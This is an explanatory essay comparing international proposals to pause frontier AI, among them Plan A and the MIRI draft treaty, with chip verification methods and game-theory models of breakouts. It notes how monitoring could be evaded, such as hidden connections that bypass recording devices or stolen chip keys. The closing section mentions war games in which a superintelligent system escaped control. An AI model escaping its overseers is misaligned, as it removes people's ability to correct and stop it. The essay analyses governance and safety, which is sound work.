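The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a stricter agreement on behalf of MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

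| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Delay superintelligence until about 2040 | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe to build, perhaps for decades |
| Limits on training | A shared ceiling on capability, which stops rising around 2035 | A ban above 10²⁴ computing operations, with approval and monitoring from 10²² |
| Limits on chips | Licensed data centres, and at most fourfold growth a year | At most 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside monitored sites |
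| Declarations and inspections | Each side declares its compute, and the other audits it | Owners must report chips, and inspectors have continuing access to them |
| Research | Continues, but companies publish their methods | Bans on work that leads toward superintelligence or weakens verification |
| Response to violations | Destruction of computing capacity added since the deal | Sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the project |
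| Outsiders | They accept the rules and share the benefits | They get benefits for joining and face pressure if they refuse |

### How Plan A would work

Plan A is a story told year by year. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the two governments make a deal in 2029. They pause around 2035, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes how the deal would begin:

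1. The two governments tell the few companies that make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to the factories.
2. They locate the chips already in use. Most are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records help to trace the rest.
3. They move nearly all of these chips to licensed data centres that the other country can audit.
4. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba train new models there, below a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time.

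The data centres run only existing models for a period before training resumes, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*.

Companies would have to publish how they train their models, though not their customers' conversations or the model weights. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says this would let outsiders spot dangerous methods or hidden biases, and companies would gain less from racing to find secret improvements. The United States would lose its lead in algorithms, which Kokotajlo calls a serious concession to China. In return, the deal would lock in some of the American advantage in compute.

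The most unusual part of the plan deals with a collapse of the agreement. Compute would keep growing during the slowdown, so a race that resumed in 2036 would be much faster than one in 2029. To prevent this, each country would be able to shut down or destroy the data centres its rival had built since the deal. The rival would control off switches in some of them. Others would be in third countries, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its territory. This resembles MAIM, except that both sides would agree beforehand to leave their data centres exposed.

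Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### How the MIRI draft would work

The MIRI draft would stop development much sooner. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed limit. The draft would let people keep using existing models but not train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better algorithms make models more capable for the same amount of computation.

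The limit on chips supports the limit on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each carried out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate, together they would reach 10²² operations in under three weeks but need about five years to reach 10²⁴. A small group could therefore exceed the approval threshold without permission, but it would take years to break the outright ban.

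The United States and China would lead an executive council, which other important countries could join later. The two could also rely on their own intelligence agencies to check on each other. The draft includes a plan for building up to the full agreement in stages, since Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not exist. They also admit that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, hurting the industry and risking the exposure of secrets, but they think racing would be worse.

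### Two smaller proposals

In 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a much more modest pause. Once AI passed certain capability thresholds, the United States would halt frontier development for a month and host an international convention to draft treaties on what should follow. A rival could hardly overtake the United States in a month, so the pause would need little verification. But in 1946 the UN commission on atomic energy took six months to vote on one plan, so a month might produce little more than an agenda.

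Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, would limit offensive weapons instead of AI development. He expects advanced AI to let states design and build defences quickly and on a huge scale. Rivals could use it to make themselves hard to attack, while letting each other see enough to know that neither was preparing an attack. This would move them toward the safest of Jervis's four situations without requiring them to give up AI's benefits or police research. The approach would work less well for software, where the same skills serve attack and defence. It would also do little about loss of control, because a dangerous AI system could come from a laboratory that never built a weapon.

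### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

A pause in development requires checks on compute because frontier AI cannot do without it. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief by scientific advisers, makes this its first argument for verifying compute. New chips are the easiest to count. Only a few factories can make them, so inspectors could record each chip as it left the production line and track it to a licensed buyer.

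Chips already in use are harder to trace, especially if smugglers have moved them. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes checks that governments could introduce in about a year to enforce export controls. A trusted server can also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The test fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from somewhere else.

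Inspectors also have to find undeclared sites. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines one existing method. Large data centres are easy to see from space and use a lot of electricity. But 16 H100s fit in two servers, which no satellite could find in an ordinary office. To find small clusters, the MIRI draft would rely on sales records, informants and surprise inspections.

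Alexander reports the Plan A team's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates in more detail that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could probably hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence. The middle estimate was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Actual H100s in that number would draw around two gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors, though newer chips would need much less. A covert project would still have to keep such a site secret for years, and the estimate doesn't include the chance of discovery.

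Negotiations could take longer than a year, and a government that expected an agreement could use the time to hide chips. Chip tracking would therefore be most useful if it began before negotiations.

### Checking what the chips are doing

The operator of a licensed data centre could still train a forbidden model while claiming to serve customers. A training job usually runs on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, whereas a small group of chips can answer a customer's question. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between groups of chips. This would make large training runs difficult, but some modern training consists largely of having a model attempt tasks, which looks much like ordinary use.

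Recomputation is a more precise check:

1. A device on the data centre's cables records a coded fingerprint of the data going in and out.
2. The operator declares which programs and data produced that traffic.
3. Inspectors choose some of this work at random and run it again on chips that both sides trust.
4. They compare the results with the fingerprints. A mismatch suggests that the chips were doing something else.

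Inspectors would need to repeat only a small share of the work. If 2% of the recorded jobs were false and inspectors checked 200 at random, they would have a 98% chance of finding at least one false job. But this works only if the device records everything. If some chips had a hidden connection that bypassed the device, their work would never appear in the sample.

Checks like these could reveal a company's most valuable secrets, and Coe and Vaynman's work on arms inspections suggests that the two governments might refuse them for that reason. One answer is to do the recomputation in a sealed room at the data centre and let only the result leave. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, considers ways for both sides to examine the hardware and code that would do the checking. Some chips can already keep data encrypted while working on it and report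 which program they are running, but neither China nor the United States would have much reason to trust such a report from the other's chips.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya tries to avoid this problem with equipment that engineers could add to existing data centres. The design is a working draft, and Cankaya asks specialists to point out mistakes. Cankaya doubts that totals, such as the number of operations used to train a model, would be enough to catch a determined cheat. This is a problem for the MIRI draft, whose main limits are totals of this kind.

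Satellite images, sales records and site inspections are available now, but checking what chips are doing is still at the prototype stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot recomputation system on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that the United States fund verification research and help build a fully verifiable data centre. Alexander expects the technology to take one to two years to get ready. Kokotajlo thinks the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Those sums are small for this industry, so time and access look like bigger obstacles than money.

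### The shrinking response window

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a country would have to respond to a breakout during a pause. In its scenario, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

The follower needs more than six months to catch up because it makes most of its progress by copying, and it has less left to copy as the gap narrows. In a simplified version of the model, the catch-up time in months is ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, where *u* is the follower's progress from copying per unit of progress from its own research, and *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. If *u* is 4 and *δ* is 0.134, the follower needs 12 months.

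During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a follower that breaks out of the pause later can do research faster and catch up sooner. It needs 8.61 months to catch up if it breaks out after 12 months, and 5.74 if it breaks out after 24, although the visible gap between the two countries' AI has not changed.

Gan then asks when a country would gain by breaking out of the pause. In the main example, the pause is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1. A country that breaks out and escapes detection gets 3.2. If its rival finds out in time, the rival restarts its own programme, and both are back in the race.

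A country therefore risks the 1.5 points it gains from the pause to try for 2.2 points. Cheating is no better on average than complying if the chance of success is at most 1.5/2.2, or 68%. If monitoring produces *m* discoveries a month on average, the chance of cheating undetected for *w* months is *e*^(−*mw*). To deter cheating, *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, so a shorter response window requires more monitoring.

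Monitoring that yields *m* discoveries a month lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. This limits *m* to at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 discoveries a month. At that rate, deterrence needs a window of at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (discoveries a month) | Value of the pause after paying for it |
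|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the burden of deterring a breakout outweighs the benefits of cooperation, and each country would do better by racing.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
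|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A country needs two months to restart after an alarm | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The rivals are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never holds |

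Shared safety research makes the pause more valuable. Gan assumes that it lowers the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Both countries then have less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause holds until month 31.8 of a planned 36. After that, a country that cheated could not catch up before the scheduled restart.

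All these dates depend on assumed inputs. Gan had no evidence to guide the choice of values for winning and survival, and took the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Different assumptions about risk change the result drastically. If a race carries the 80% risk of catastrophe that the full scenario implies, the leader would at first rather stay paused than race in response to a breakout, so its threat to restart is not believable. Safety research makes that threat believable after about six months, and the pause then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

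The result also depends on governments accepting the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating, even though an attempted breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that wanted to cut this to 10% would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. At Gan's prices, that would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the pause.

The model's more robust finding is that a pause becomes harder to keep if compute grows while capability does not. This is a serious problem for Plan A, whose pause would last five years. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, the countries would let compute grow fourfold a year. The plan would also help other countries catch up with the leader, and Gan finds that a pause between equals usually ends sooner.

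Gan's model leaves out Plan A's main safeguard, the ability to destroy a rival's newer data centres. If this safeguard worked, a country that broke out of the pause would lose most of the compute that made its breakout fast. The two governments could also restrict the growth of compute, a variant that Plan A considers promising.

### Whether self-interest could favour a pause

Gan assumes that each country would most like to break out successfully while the other holds back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when that would stop being true. In their model, a country that races takes a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Whether it races depends mainly on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be.

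A simplified example with invented odds shows how this works. Suppose two equal rivals each have a 50% chance of winning if both race or both pause. A country that races against a paused rival wins 90% of the time. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to each country.

If both countries pause, the expected value for each is 0.5. Racing alone is worth 0.765 − 0.135*C*, so a country will keep to the pause if *C* is more than about 2. If its rival races, pausing is worth 0.1 − 0.135*C* and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C*, so pausing alone makes sense only if *C* is more than about 22.

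Three of the outcomes that Roussel and colleagues describe appear here. If *C* is below 2, both countries race. If it is above 22, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so, as in the stag hunt. The remaining outcome can arise when one country is well ahead. The leader may think it can safely pause, while the country behind keeps racing because racing is its only chance to win.

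A pause is also easier to sustain when winning the race brings a smaller advantage. If the loser of a safe race still gets a payoff of 0.3, the harm from catastrophe needed to sustain a mutual pause falls from about 2 to 1.1. Agreements to share the benefits of AI could therefore help sustain a pause even if states fear catastrophe less.

The two models are quite compatible. Gan assumes a 20% risk of catastrophe when one country breaks out alone. If that risk were above 34%, with the other numbers unchanged, even a successful breakout would be worth less than the pause. Monitoring would then mainly reassure each country that the other saw the danger too.

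Roussel and colleagues admit that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, but they think governments are moving toward one. They cite warnings from scientists and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. This is better evidence about scientists and voters than about the governments that would have to sign. Trump said in September 2026 that the United States would not put on the brakes, and prominent Chinese experts rejected a general slowdown in December.

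### Better algorithms and hidden projects

A limit on computation gets weaker as algorithms improve. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would then need less than 10²⁴ in a little over two years, so the MIRI draft would no longer ban it. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research and let the coalition change the thresholds. They believed their agreement would have been strong enough in late 2025, but warned that progress could weaken it.

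A ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on chips because inspectors can't count ideas. A group with a few permitted chips could test small improvements and save them for a breakout. The MIRI draft would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, which might reveal a large secret programme but would probably miss a small one.

Plan A would let research continue and publish the results, which would also help any secret project. The plan would therefore get most of its progress from adding chips, which a hidden project cannot copy. But the researcher Tom Davidson calls this extra compute "dry tinder", because it would make a new race much faster if the deal collapsed. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* replies that researchers would also know more about alignment by then, so a faster race might not be more dangerous. That may be true, but only if the safety research succeeds.

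Alexander reports an estimate that a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to build an AI capable of an intelligence explosion. Members of the Plan A team disagreed about secret projects while writing the scenario, and they list the topic as needing more research. If such a project needed only three years, a party that cheated could be ahead by the end of a five-year pause.

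### Countries outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by only the United States and China might gain a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. Other countries would therefore have to join, though not all of them at first.

The United States and China have considerable influence over other countries because few could build advanced chips without American, Chinese or allied suppliers. But that influence is greatest while frontier AI needs many thousands of chips. If better algorithms let a university train a dangerous model, the agreement would have to cover far more places. Alexander accepts this and treats it as a reason to finish the safety work within a few decades.

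Under the MIRI draft, the coalition would sanction countries that refused to join and, if necessary, disrupt their projects. Those countries might see little difference between a safety agreement and two great powers protecting their position. Plan A offers them data centres on their territory, access to the resulting AI and a share of the wealth, but Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". France and West Germany got smaller countries to join the coal and steel community partly by giving them real votes, and a lasting pause would probably need something similar.

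### Who controls the monitors

Critics also worry that monitoring AI would create a surveillance state. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander answers that Plan A's chip rules would apply to factories, buyers such as Google, and data centres, so most people would never own anything that inspectors wanted to see.

This works well for chips but less well for research. *Article IX* of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is related to MIRI's draft, would let an international agency monitor the employment and whereabouts of people who had worked on banned topics. An authoritarian government could use the same power against critics, and scientists in a democracy would reasonably object to it. Courts and narrow definitions could reduce the danger, though narrow definitions are easier to evade.

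The switches in Plan A also give rival states leverage over each other. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036, and most of the economy depends on AI. A rival that could turn off much of that economy could demand concessions on Taiwan or trade without accusing anyone of cheating. It would have a reason to hold back, because it could lose its own data centres in return, but a criminal who stole access to the switches would not.

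In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a verified pause would still require governments to trust the first declarations of compute, the monitoring equipment and the people who settle disputes. Monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule, but it doesn't give the country a reason to keep following the rule as its power and leaders change. The end of New START supports this argument, since the United States and Russia abandoned inspections for political reasons, not because the equipment had failed.

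### The cost of waiting

A pause could delay medicines and other benefits of advanced AI. The MIRI draft would keep today's models in use, but it might prevent much better ones for decades. *Plan A by AI 2040* would give up far less. It projects that the American economy would grow by about 85% a year in the early 2030s even with the restrictions, though it describes growth of 30–60% as more likely. Many economists would regard even that as fantasy.

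Waiting also leaves people exposed to dangers that advanced AI might remove, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Suppose those dangers carry a 0.2% chance of destroying civilisation each year. A ten-year delay would add about two percentage points of risk, so on this measure it would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that. It could easily do so by the estimate of someone who puts that risk at 10%, but not if they put it at 1%. This calculation leaves out people who would die during the delay from diseases that AI could have cured.

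The safety gained from a pause also depends on what happens afterward. In Gan's model, a 24-month mutual pause cuts the risk of global catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the danger ends once either country completes its development safely. If the other country then has to complete its own development just as dangerously, the risk is still 79%. Unless countries share what they learn about safety, a long pause could achieve little.

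### Getting governments to start

An agreement signed in 2029 would have to survive American presidential elections in 2032 and 2036 before its planned end in 2040. AI companies might fight it because they would have to publish their best methods. But their position is less uniform than it was. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and senior scientists at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind had signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Even those who support a slower pace in general may be less willing to give competitors the methods behind their best models.

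Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He thinks Chinese developers learn so much from American ones that an American slowdown would slow them too. Gan's model partly supports this, since the follower makes 81% of its initial progress by copying. But some domestic rules could backfire if China kept racing. In the model, a limit on the monthly risk from American AI would raise the global risk from 80% to 97%, because it would slow American companies mostly at the end, when AI was most dangerous and the follower could catch up. A steady limit on compute for capability research, with more compute for safety, would lower the global risk to 41%.

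Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 war games on the future of AI. Players representing the United States and China quite often agreed to shut down their data centres, but usually only after a superintelligent system had escaped control. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. That would be far too long in such a crisis, which is a reason to build and test the technology before either government decides on a pause.
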